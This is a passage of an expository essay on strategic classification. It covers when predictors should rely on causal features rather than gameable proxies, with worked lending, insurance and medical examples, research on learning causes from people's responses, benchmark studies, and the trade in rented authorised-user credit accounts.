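Suppose half of the applicants for health insurance have a condition, and a course of treatment lowers the share to a third. A follow-up test then shows for certain who still has it. The insurer accepts people whose estimated chance of having the condition is below 40 percent. If the insurer ignores the test, it accepts everyone who takes the course. If it uses the test, it accepts only two-thirds of them. When the course costs four-fifths of what acceptance is worth, people take it only if the insurer ignores the test.

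| Rule | What people do | Squared error of the forecast | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the course only (the cause) | Take the course | 0.22 | 33% |
| Uses the course and the test (the stable blanket) | Nothing | 0.25 | 50% |

The rule that uses less information is better here because it gives people a reason to do something that makes them healthier and more predictable. The probabilities come from an example by Kühne and colleagues. People in that example have a less natural aim, which is to keep the average of the squared forecast low, but the order reverses in the same way.

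### The worst case over all predictors

Lemma 2 leaves out rivals that use the manipulable effects. Kühne and colleagues ask whether such a rival could have a lower worst-case loss, which matters because the worst case is an upper limit on the loss from any response. Theorem 5 rules this out under a condition on what people are able to do. For every environment they can bring about, they must also be able to bring about another one in which

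- the features in the stable blanket are distributed as before, and
- the features ruled out in step 2 add nothing to what the permitted features reveal about the outcome.

In that other environment, the ruled-out features don't improve a rival's predictions, so its loss is at least as high as that of f_SB. Since the loss of f_SB is the same in both environments, the rival's worst loss is at least as high as the worst loss of f_SB.

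An easier-to-check version of the condition has two parts. First, people must be able to replace all the manipulable direct effects with pure noise while everything else works as before. Second, none of the outcome's other direct effects can be downstream of a manipulable one. The mining example meets both parts if claimants could all answer the questionnaire by tossing a coin and the scan doesn't depend on their answers. The condition can fail if people can only change a feature slightly, because the feature then stays informative in every environment.

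Example 7 in the paper shows what can go wrong when an untouched effect is downstream of a manipulable one. Half of all people have a condition, and a test for it has a switch. The test is always right when the switch is off, but wrong with probability p < 1/2 when it is on. People can set the switch however they like, including based on whether they have the condition.

The switch is then a manipulable effect of the condition, and the test result lies downstream of it, so step 2 rules out both. The stable blanket is empty. Its forecast is 50 percent for everybody, with a squared error of 1/4. A better predictor believes the test completely when the switch is off, and forecasts 1 − p or p, depending on the result, when it is on. Its squared error is

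P(switch on) · p(1 − p) ≤ p(1 − p)

If p is 0.1, that is at most 0.09. People can at most reduce a perfect test's reliability to 90 percent, but the stable blanket still excludes the test.

For numerical outcomes and squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph with this arrangement allows some equations under which the stable blanket is not the best choice in the worst case. Under other equations on the same graph, it is the best choice. A decision-maker who knows only the graph therefore can't tell whether the stable blanket is too cautious.

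### Simulated games

The simulations by Kühne and colleagues described earlier used the five-feature graph. Neural networks simulated the people who respond, and could shift X₁ and X₄ by up to a bound b. In the linear version, we can calculate each predictor's error from the equations. The table gives these errors for people who want a low forecast and therefore lower X₄ as far as they can.

| Predictor | Squared error if nobody responds | With b = 0.5 | With b = 1 |
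|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes (X₁, X₂) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket (X₁, X₂, X₃) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All five features | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Adding one effect that people's responses leave unchanged halves the causal predictor's error, and the error stays constant as b grows. The predictor with all five features is the most accurate until b reaches about 0.45, a small change of about a seventh of the standard deviation of X₄. Once b exceeds about 0.66, it is also less accurate than the predictor that uses only the direct causes.

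In the nonlinear version, the stable blanket again had a lower error than the direct causes, but its error rose as people's changes got larger. As the bound on those changes went from 0.25 to 1, only about a fifth of the rise came from mistakes in the fitted function. Most of it came from people lowering X₁, which moved the outcome to values where X₃ is less informative about it, without changing the relation between the stable blanket and the outcome.

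### The light tunnel

The same researchers also played the game on the light tunnel. Its light source has red, green and blue settings, and a pair of sensors at each of three positions measures infrared and visible light. The outcome was whether the infrared reading at position 1 exceeded 12,500. The features were the three colour settings and the four readings at positions 2 and 3.

An infrared lamp and a rotating polarising filter could alter only the readings at position 3, by amounts that depended on the outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 observations in each of three training environments, one unaltered and two altered to different degrees. An automated opponent then picked one of 49 candidate environments, each with its own lamp and filter settings, to make the average forecast as low as possible. Some of the settings reversed the pattern used in training. At a bound of 0.1,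 the opponent could choose among the five environments closest to a reference setting, and at 0.5, among the closest 24. It based its choice on 500 observations from each environment, and the researchers measured the predictor's error on another 500.

On the presumed causal graph, the stable blanket is just the three colours. But the hidden cause that the researchers suspected, such as background light, would affect every sensor. The readings at position 2 would then carry information about it, and so about the outcome. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the construction to graphs of this kind. With that extension, the set to use is the colours plus both readings at position 2. (Hidden causes can also leave several candidate sets, and the graph then doesn't always determine which one predicts best.)

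The readings at position 2 are proxies, like the degree in the lending example. They are related to the outcome through a hidden cause, and neither cause it nor result from it. A degree would be just as safe for a lender to use if nobody could get one in response to the lender's rule.

The results fitted the corrected graph. The opponent could lower the average forecast substantially only when the predictor used all seven features, and at large bounds that predictor had the highest error. The predictor that used the colours and the position 2 readings had a lower error than the one that used the colours alone, and its error stayed nearly constant whatever the opponent did. At bounds of 0.1 or more, no other predictor had a lower error.

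### Finding the set without the graph

One of the predictors in the light tunnel reached the same set of features without using a graph. Simply fitting a regression to data from several environments wouldn't have been a reliable way to do this, as an example from Pfister and colleagues shows. Let X₁ cause Y, and let X₂ be an effect of Y that also shifts between environments. Every noise term has a variance of 1, and the shifts have variance V. A regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of

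1 / (2 + V)

The weight is 0.5 with no shifts and still 0.1 when V is 8. The regression drops the unstable effect completely only as the shifts become infinitely strong, so it fails if people later respond much more strongly than they did in the training data.

Pfister and colleagues therefore test for stability directly, in a method called stabilized regression. Kühne and colleagues adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes and call the result stabilized classification. In the light tunnel it worked as follows:

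1. For each of the 128 possible sets of features, test whether the outcome depends on the environment once the set is known. Keep the sets for which the test doesn't reject stability at the 5 percent level.
2. Fit a classifier to each remaining set and score its forecasts on observations left out of the fitting.
3. Take the best-scoring set and recompute its score on 250 random resamples of the data. Keep every set that scores at least as well as the lowest 5 percent of these.
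4. Average the forecasts from the sets that are left, with equal weights.

Averaging is meant to limit the damage from a mistaken test, which could be large if everything depended on one set. In the light tunnel, only one set, the colours with both position 2 readings, passed steps 1 and 3, so choosing the single most predictive stable set would have given the same features. The experiment shows that the screening can work on physical measurements, but it doesn't test the averaging.

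The data also favoured the screening, because the researchers had already altered the readings at position 3 in two of the three training environments. A lender would not have such data if its applicants had never gamed a feature.

### When almost every feature is an effect

Many prediction tasks offer few causes to choose from. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use the term "anticausal" for predicting a cause from its effects. Their example is handwriting, where the digit a person means to write causes the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, consider most machine learning tasks anticausal. Diagnosis is another example, since diseases cause symptoms. A classifier restricted to causes would have no features for recognizing handwritten digits. For diagnosis, it could use a patient's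 age and exposure to risks, but not symptoms, scans or blood tests.

A different relation tends to stay fixed in these tasks. How a disease shows up in a scan, P(x|y), doesn't depend on how many people have the disease, whereas the chance that someone with a given scan is ill, P(y|x), does. With a scan that is right 90 percent of the time, a positive result means a 32 percent chance of disease if 5 percent of patients are ill, and a 69 percent chance if 20 percent are. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities once we know how common the outcome has become:

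P′(y|x) = P(x|y) · P′(y) / Σ P(x|y) · P′(y)

The sum is over the possible outcomes, and P′ denotes probabilities in the new population. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives a way to estimate P′(y) from the outputs of an existing predictor, even an inaccurate one.

Including the causes of a disease can make this correction unnecessary. In the mining example, a positive scan alone means an 86 percent chance of disease, but it would mean 74 percent if only a tenth of claimants had long careers. If the agency also knows a claimant's career length, the chance is the same in both populations. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. Their result applies when a characteristic such as age affects both a disease and a measurement that depends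 on the disease, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG). The measurement and the characteristic together form an invariant set, but the measurement alone generally doesn't. In one of their simulations, a predictor without the characteristic did worse than guessing once the population had changed enough.

The gain was small on real recordings. Blaas and colleagues used a public collection of 21,837 ECGs and built test samples in which the share of patients over 74 rose from 25 percent to as much as 90 percent. Adding age improved the predictions slightly for some diagnoses and not for others. They suggest that heart disease may affect an ECG much more strongly than age affects heart disease, in which case adding age would help little. They also warn that adding a characteristic related to the disease only through a hidden common cause can make a predictor less robust.

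All of these corrections assume that P(x|y) stays the same, but people change it when they fake a symptom. The stable blanket helps only if there are some effects they can't manipulate. A spam filter may have no such effects, because the sender writes the whole message. If it has no recorded causes of spam either, its stable blanket is empty, and a filter limited to it would give every message the same score. The filter has to use features that senders can manipulate, and either anticipate the manipulation or give those features less weight, as in Frankel and Kartik's search engine.

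## How can a decision-maker learn which features are causes?

A lender that wants to use only causal features has to know which features are causal. Most of the results so far take this knowledge as given. Old records often aren't enough to identify the causal features, and comparing environments helps only if people in some of them have already gamed the proxies.

### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

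Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that lead people to improve would also be a method for finding causes. Imagine a program that takes an institution's records and the cost of every possible change. It returns a rule that raises the average outcome once people respond, or reports that no such rule exists. Suppose we also know the skeleton of the causal graph, meaning which pairs of variables have an arrow between them but not which way it points. The program can then settle the arrows one at a time:

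1. Pick a linked pair, such as income and repayment, and treat repayment as the outcome.
2. Tell the program that people can change their income for free and can't afford to change anything else.
3. If the program returns a rule, changing income can raise repayment, so the arrow runs from income to repayment. If it reports that no rule exists, the arrow runs the other way.

One run per arrow is enough to find the directions of all the arrows in the graph. Records alone generally don't determine these directions, so no program can do this job in every case using only records and costs. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that people can always raise an effect, on average, by changing its cause. The second assumption would fail if a higher income made repayments more variable without changing their average.

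The theorem is about improvement and does not limit how accurately anyone can predict. In the mining example, the scan lets the agency decide correctly 90 percent of the time without making any claimant healthier. The theorem also does not show that a particular lender will fail. The proof gives the program invented costs, a new set for each arrow, whereas a lender faces only the real ones and might find a good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se", though they think attempts without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

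The theorem also assumes that the program gets no data beyond the records it starts with. But a lender can get more data by publishing a rule and seeing what happens to repayment.

### Learning by refitting

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary refitting can reveal which features are causes, because people's responses provide evidence. Suppose a university's records show that high-school grades and the make of car parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families rent them, but the students do no better, so the next refit gives cars less weight. If it rewards grades, students study and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

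Suppose each past applicant's car score equals their grade score, and success depends only on grades. The university could put all the weight on grades, all of it on cars, or half on each, and fit the old records equally well. It puts half on each, and every family then raises its car score by 10 points. Its forecasts of success are now 5 points too high, and the only weights that fit both the old and the new records are 1 for grades and 0 for cars.

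Refitting can also get stuck. In another of their examples, the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂, everyone starts at zero on both features, and both are equally hard to change. The first rule favours x₁, so everyone raises x₁ by 1 and the outcome rises by 1. Any weight on x₂ fits these records because x₂ is always zero, and a common convention is to choose the smallest weight, which is zero. Nobody then changes x₂, and the decision-maker never discovers that it matters twice as much as x₁.

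Bechavod and colleagues solve this by adding a large weight in a direction that the records haven't covered. With d features, their guarantee holds only if there are at least d periods between refits and the decision-maker sees everyone's new features and outcomes. Doubling the number of features takes more than eight times as many people for the same guaranteed precision. They prefer refitting to rewarding one feature at a time because a bank would not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers just to learn. But their solution can require a bank to give a large reward for something whose effect it doesn't know.

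In their model, the old records are ambiguous only because some features always vary together. The model has no hidden cause correlated with the features, but lending probably does. In the example with one cause and one proxy, a regression on the old records gives a degree a weight of 40 percentage points. If everyone then gets a degree and the lender pools the old and new records, the weight falls to 27 points. More rounds of the same kind lower it towards 20 points but never to zero, because the people without degrees in the old records still repay only 30 percent of the time.

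### The published rule as an instrument

The lender can avoid this problem by comparing what happens under different rules instead of comparing different people. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) treats the published rule as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to the hidden causes.

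Suppose a lender tries two rules on similar groups of applicants and compares those groups with one that saw no rule. An activity such as an evening course can lead to both a degree and better-paid work, so each rule shifts both features.

| Published rule | High earners | Graduates | Applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rewards degrees | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| Rewards high income | 70% | 60% | 56% |

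Looking only at the degree rule, the lender might conclude that 30 points more graduates produced 3 points more repayment, and so credit a degree with raising a person's chance of repaying by 10 points. Two-stage least squares, the method that Harris and colleagues use, separates the two features. The first stage estimates how the rules shift the features, and the second estimates how they shift the outcome. If a is the effect of a high income and b the effect of a degree, the table gives

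10a + 30b = 3

20a + 10b = 6

The solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0, which are the true effects in the example. With many rules and noisy data, regressions replace these exact differences.

This works even when income and status are already linked, because the three groups contain the same mix of statuses. It also works if only low-status people respond to the income rule. That was the unfavourable case earlier, in which a quarter of all applicants moved up and overall repayment rose by 7.5 points, and 7.5 divided by 25 is again 0.3. (If income helped some people more than others, the figure would describe those who moved.)

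Harris and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated applicants modelled on the records of 1,000 real students. They gave SAT scores no effect on college grades, but let students' backgrounds affect both. An ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised grades by about 0.05 of a grade point, and adding more data did not remove the error. The error in the estimate that used the instrument shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of applicants.

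Lending would break at least two of the method's assumptions, including that the lender sees every applicant's outcome, even for people it refuses. In the case where 80 percent of high earners have high status, suppose the lender first approves everyone and then only high earners. If half of the low earners move up, repayment among borrowers rises from 50 to 70 percent, while the share of borrowers with high incomes rises from 50 to 100 percent. The lender would estimate the effect of income at 40 points instead of 30.

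The other problem is the exclusion assumption that the rule affects repayment only through the recorded features. Borrowers might take less care over their payments once they know that only income counts. If this lowered repayment under the income rule from 56 to 53 percent, the two equations would give income an effect of 12 points and a degree an effect of 6. Harris and colleagues show that no method can recover the true effects in general if people can also change hidden causes. If a hidden feature always changes by the same amount as a recorded one, the data look the same whether each adds 1 to the outcome or the recorded one adds 2 and the hidden one adds nothing. They consider their method suited to admissions, where students can't easily change their background, but a rule that rewards grades might also change unrecorded study habits.

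Faked features distort the estimates from all these methods. If half of the people who report a higher income are lying, the estimated effect of income is half the true effect. A lender that sees only reported incomes may still want the smaller estimate, because it measures what happens when reported incomes rise.

### When the three aims conflict

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) examines what a decision-maker can still learn when people can change hidden causes. The answer depends on whether the decision-maker wants to improve people's outcomes, predict them accurately, or estimate each feature's causal effect.

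The easiest goal is to improve outcomes. The decision-maker publishes no rule in one round, rewards a different feature in each of the next d rounds, and records how much the average outcome rises each time compared with the first round. The best rule of a given overall size weights each feature in proportion to that rise. In the lending table, the rise is 3 points for a degree and 6 for income, so if both rules offered the same reward, a degree should get half as much weight as income. A degree has no effect on repayment itself, but rewarding it leads some people to better jobs. The lender doesn't have to know why a reward works or what hidden features there are.

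Their example of conflict involves a car insurer that sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Buying a new car makes people drive more defensively to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle gives them a useful skill but also makes them more reckless. Minivan drivers tend to be careful parents. The table is calculated from the numbers in the example.

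| Feature | Direct effect on safety | Change in safety when the insurer rewards it | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 0 | +2 | Making customers safer |
| Drives a minivan | 0 | 0 | Predicting who is safe |
| Has a motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 | Estimating causal effects |

Of the three features, only the licence is a cause. An insurer that rewarded only causes would therefore make its customers more dangerous and underestimate their claims.

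For prediction, Shavit and colleagues show that when people's changes are unrelated to their starting features, the expected squared error is the sum of a constant, the error on people's original features, and the error in predicting how their changes affect the outcome. A proxy such as the minivan can reduce the error on original features, while the true causal weights remove the error on changes if every cause is recorded. The error on changes matters more as people respond more. This is much the same trade-off as in Frankel and Kartik's search engine. The number of rounds needed to find the best compromise grows as some power of d, and the method is guaranteed to work only if the rule fitted to the old records overestimates how much people's changes help them.

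Estimating causal effects takes about as many rounds as improving outcomes, but it works only if the decision-maker sees every feature that affects the outcome. In that case, the true causal weights serve both prediction and estimation. Shavit and colleagues say these weights also serve the aim of improving outcomes, but their own formula for that aim gives extra weight to causes that are easier to change.

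### Recovering the whole graph

The methods so far estimate each feature's effect on the outcome. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) also recovers the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, including those between features, by using the fact that people's responses break only some of the relations between variables.

Suppose the employer in the earlier open-source example starts to reward contributions, and more people contribute. If contributing builds skill, people with a given number of contributions are as skilled as before. If contributions only reflect skill people already have, the newcomers are less skilled than earlier contributors with the same number of contributions, so the relation between contributions and skill changes.

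For n features, the first of their algorithms publishes n rules, each of which rewards one feature. It then works down from the top of the graph:

1. Look for a feature whose relation to each of its neighbours stays the same under the rule that rewards it, once we hold fixed the features already known to be upstream of it.
2. Point all of that feature's remaining arrows away from it, and set it aside.
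3. If no remaining feature passes the test, the outcome must be at the top, so point its remaining arrows away from it.
4. Repeat until every arrow has a direction.

This works only if very small changes cost almost nothing, so that people always change the rewarded feature at least a little. Under more general costs, they might change only something upstream of it. Another algorithm handles that case when the equations are additive, but it may need n(n − 1)/2 rules. Yan and colleagues also show that when all equations and costs are linear, a decision-maker can find the best trade-offs between accuracy and improvement with at most 2n rules, without learning which features are causes.

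To recover the graph, the decision-maker must know its skeleton, see everyone's features and outcomes before and after they respond, and have unlimited data. People must also know the graph to find the easiest way to raise their score. Finally, there must be no hidden common causes, an assumption that the lending example violates.

When status affects only education and repayment, the algorithm wrongly labels degrees an effect of repayment. This mistake is harmless because a causal classifier would leave degrees out anyway. But suppose income is linked to status too. When the lender rewards income and every low earner moves up, repayment among high earners falls from 80 to 65 percent. Income then fails the test, and the algorithm labels it an effect of repayment, even though it is the only true cause. A causal classifier based on that graph would have no features.

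### What the experiments cost

The table shows how many rules each method needs. If a method's experiment requires a period with no rule, the count includes that period. The last column applies to a lender with forty columns of data.

| Method | What it recovers | Rules for d features | Rules for 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod and colleagues | Effect of each feature | d | 40 |
| Harris and colleagues | Effect of each feature, despite fixed hidden causes | At least d + 1 | At least 41 |
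| Shavit and colleagues, for outcomes | Rule that improves outcomes most | d + 1 | 41 |
| Shavit and colleagues, for causal effects | Effect of each feature, if every cause is recorded | d + 2 | 42 |
| Yan and colleagues | Causal graph | d, or up to d(d − 1)/2 | 40, or up to 780 |

If loans last a year and the lender tries one rule at a time, even the shortest of these experiments takes forty years. Shavit and colleagues consider such methods best suited to settings where outcomes arrive quickly, such as short-term credit. They also note that their method for improving outcomes fixes its rules in advance, so a lender can try all the rules at the same time on separate groups. Applicants with identical records would then face different rules, which regulators might not allow.

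Applicants pay for much of what the lender learns. In the earlier example, a degree cost non-graduates from 0 to 40,000, and approval was worth 8,000 to them. If the lender rewards degrees to test whether they raise repayment, 1,000 of every 10,000 applicants will get one, at an average cost of 4,000. Together they spend 4 million, and the lender learns that degrees don't raise repayment. Refitting limits this waste because the weight on a proxy drops after people have gamed it for a few periods, at least when no hidden cause keeps the weight high.

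Trying out rules can also be unfair. Harris and colleagues prove that a rule that gives weight to a proxy can score two applicants differently even if they have the same causal features and the same ability to improve them. But a decision-maker has to give proxies weight to learn that they are proxies. In the simulation with SAT scores, each applicant faced a randomly drawn rule, and more than a third of those rules lowered the prediction for applicants with higher SAT scores. A real university could vary its weights much less, but halving their spread would require about four times as many applicants for the same precision.

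A lender that has changed its rules over the years can apply the instrument method to its existing records, with no further burden on anyone. This works only if the changes were unrelated to the applicants' hidden causes of repayment. Lenders often tighten their rules when they expect more defaults, and a lender that did so would mistake the effects of a bad year for effects of the new rule.

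## What do real data show?

Few institutions can spend years testing rules on their applicants, so most real evidence about causal features comes from data collected for other reasons. Some researchers train classifiers on one population and test them on another, whose members differ but haven't responded to the classifier. Others study scoring systems that people knew about and tried to influence, such as credit scores and search rankings. The studies of scoring systems are closer to the lender's problem, but only the tests on new populations include a large comparison of classifiers that use causal features with classifiers that use all features.

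### Sixteen tests on new populations

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) assembled 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has records from different domains, which in the diabetes task are racial groups. They trained classifiers in some domains, then tested them on other people from the same domains and on people from a new domain.

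The researchers classed the features by hand, with help from published research, government sources and a doctor. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is very unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, that left sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. A wider group, "arguably causal", added features such as obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. For some tasks, the researchers also listed effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes.

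| Outcome to predict | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Effects of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none listed |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none listed |

They trained about 42,000 models on these groups of features, using methods from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the old domains and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well in every task as those that used only the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

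Accuracy might still have been more stable with causal features, so Nastl and Hardt also measured how far it fell between the old domains and the new one. Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. It fell less with causal features in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome. Sometimes the choice of features hardly mattered. In the diabetes task, for example, accuracy fell by four or five percentage points with every group of features, and the resulting accuracies were within about 1.5 points of each other.

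In five of the tasks, the researchers classed some features as effects. Models that used only these effects did no better than a constant guess in the old domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet in all five tasks, adding the effects to a model that used the causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

The researchers acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some features, so they removed causal features one at a time, added extra features to the wider group one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost nothing beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some models did better in the new domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding, even though that feature is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

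Automatic methods for finding causes did not help. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers ran it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result. Invariant risk minimization and similar training methods never outperformed ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

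All these results concern accuracy, which can fall even if the relation between causes and outcome stays the same, as in the example with three income levels. We therefore can't tell from them whether that relation changed. But the causal classifiers were neither steadier nor more accurate than the alternatives, and most users would want a classifier to be both.

### Why the causal features did no better

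Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where the causal classifiers were furthest behind: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the features labelled causal were unstably related to the outcome, including race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulty seeing for public insurance. Many of the non-causal features barely shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden causes were interfering, so the tasks don't meet the conditions under which causal features should be stable.

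A third possibility is that the other causes vary. The plots give a separate value for each feature, and the relation between a single cause and the outcome can change just because the other causes do. For instance, the repayment rate among high earners depends on how many of them have high status.

The reply explains the results but is little help to a lender. Nastl and Hardt chose causal features from research and expert advice, much as a careful institution would, and many were still unstable. Machlanski and colleagues object that nobody tested the features for stability before using them. But such a test would also have kept stable proxies, so the classifier would no longer have been causal.

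They also ran a small simulation in which the outcome follows

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for several features labelled non-causal, and a and b are fixed weights. In the training data s is 1. The model with all the features did better if s was still 1 in the test data, and worse if s had become −1. But r enters the equation in the same way as x. The simulation therefore shows that dropping features helps when their relation to the outcome reverses, which would be just as true if those features were causes.

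Reddy and colleagues blame hidden causes that are more common in some environments than in others. One of their examples is predicting who receives food stamps, where each American state has its own eligibility rules. They report that hidden confounding is widespread in real tabular benchmarks and that informative non-causal features improve accuracy in new environments. They also prove that when hidden causes shift, a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment as well as those that hold everywhere.

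The lending example shows how a proxy can help. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where 80 percent of applicants at every income have high status, instead of 50 percent. High earners there repay 80 percent of the time instead of 65, and low earners 50 percent instead of 35. A forecast from income alone is therefore 15 points too low for both groups.

The degree still matches status as it did before. Once the degree is added as a predictor, the old rates are too low by about 4 points for graduates and 10 points for other people. Three-quarters of the applicants in this town are graduates, so the average error is only about 5 points. Knowing who has a degree accounts for most of what is different about the new applicants.

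| What changes | Average error of the forecast from income | Average error of the forecast from income and degree |
|---|---|---|
| A new town has more high-status applicants | 15 points | 5 points |
| Everyone in the old town gets a degree | 0 points | 20 points |

The bottom row shows the earlier case in which degrees became very easy to get. The proxy reduces the error in a new town, but it causes all of the error once people game it.

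### Do these results count against causal features?

Most differences between places and years give nobody a reason to break the link between a proxy and the outcome. People who respond to a classifier do have a reason, because they look for the feature that is easiest to change and still wins approval. A proxy that has stayed reliable across fifty states could therefore fail within months of a lender announcing that it will reward that proxy.

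Nastl and Hardt's explanation of their results fits this view. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one also makes the fewest in the other. Under this condition, which is covariate shift for the full set of features, dropping an informative feature can lower accuracy but not raise it. When people game a proxy, they change the outcome's distribution given the full set of features, so the explanation no longer applies.

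Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive conditions for a dataset to be a useful test of causal methods. The misleading correlations must reverse in the new domain, or become much weaker relative to the noise. When they reverse, accuracy in the old domains is not a good guide to accuracy in the new one. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the same group of features did best in both the old and new domains, which suggests that few of those tasks contain a reversal.

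Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem that causal features give the smallest worst-case error, but they doubt that real shifts are often bad enough for the worst case to matter. In simulated data, they found that causal features did best only after a strong shift. They think it is now up to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where these methods do best. They suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the hospital's computer system. Neither involves people trying to influence a prediction.

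Their results still matter to a lender because dropping proxies can reduce accuracy far more than it did in the lending example. Accuracy fell by five percentage points there, but in seven of the sixteen real tasks the causal features alone predicted almost nothing. An institution with data like that would need to expect a great deal of gaming before a causal classifier made sense.

The other is that a lender's applicants also change for reasons unrelated to its rule, such as a recession or a new branch. Lemma 2 doesn't cover those changes. Even a true effect can differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. A lender that drops the degree to guard against gaming gives up some of its protection against other changes.

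### Deciding after the first outcomes arrive

A lender doesn't have to settle this in advance if it can see some outcomes from the new population. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how many of these outcomes it needs. They argue that predictors built on invariant features often do worse than ordinarily trained ones on realistic benchmarks because the training data usually don't identify which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict poorly in the population the user cares about.

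In their setting, the learner has plenty of old data, a few outcomes from the new population, and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. It fits one linear predictor to the old data for each set, then uses the new outcomes to choose among them. Let Δ be the gap in squared error between the best predictor and its rivals in the new population. If the old data are plentiful and the features haven't shifted too far, the number of new outcomes needed is of the order

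log(number of candidate sets) / Δ

Kostin and colleagues also prove that even with only two candidates and unlimited old data, no method can reliably pick the better one from far fewer than 1/Δ outcomes. Large shifts make Δ large, so that is when causal knowledge is most useful.

In the lending example, the two candidate feature sets are income alone and income with the degree. Once everyone has a degree, the forecast from income alone has a squared error 0.04 lower. If only 60 percent of non-graduates have got a degree, the difference is 0.008, and the lender needs about five times as many outcomes to tell which forecast is better. By the same formula, choosing among all the subsets of forty features takes forty times as many outcomes as choosing between two sets.

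This is encouraging for short-term loans, where outcomes arrive quickly. But the theory assumes that the new population stays fixed while the learner chooses, and a lender's applicants change when its rule does.

### Rented credit histories

The trade in authorised-user accounts is the best-documented case of people gaming a proxy in lending. In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner estimated how far the trade could distort credit scores and what lenders would lose by ignoring such accounts. They used about 232,000 credit records from 2003 and repayments up to the end of 2004. Their scoring model, which Fed staff built to resemble commercial ones, ranks people from 0 to 100. More than a third of the sample had at least one authorised-user account.

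To simulate the trade, they added one excellent account to every record. It was opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit and no late payments. Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. Among people with a "thin file", meaning at most two accounts of their own, the average score rose from 45 to 64.

The added account moved about half of the subprime borrowers with thin files into a better category. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments, it moved only about 8 percent up to the next category. The 28 percent figure given above for all subprime borrowers comes from the study's 2013 version. Kühne and colleagues report that, in that version, the account also moved 35 percent of "near-prime" borrowers into a better category. Buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000 for such an account.

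The economists then refitted the model without any authorised-user accounts. One standard measure of a score's accuracy is the largest gap, across all score cutoffs, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers at or below the cutoff. It fell from 57.1 to 57.0 points. The 2013 version found a statistically significant loss of accuracy among people with thin files, but not overall.

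Authorised-user accounts help predict repayment even though authorised users don't owe the debt. Avery and colleagues suggest that some of these people can rely on the account holder for money in hard times, while others manage the finances of a household they share. Either circumstance would be a hidden cause of repayment, with the account as its proxy. A stranger who pays to be added to the account gets no such support.

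These accounts are most informative about the same people who can gain most by renting one. Dropping the accounts therefore harms honest applicants with thin files, but keeping them rewards dishonest ones. FICO ended up giving the accounts less weight, which resembles the compromise that Frankel and Kartik recommend, while a rival score, VantageScore, left them out. It would be informative to compare how the two scores performed once the trade had begun, but Avery and colleagues didn't do this, and they list reduced weight among the options they hadn't evaluated.

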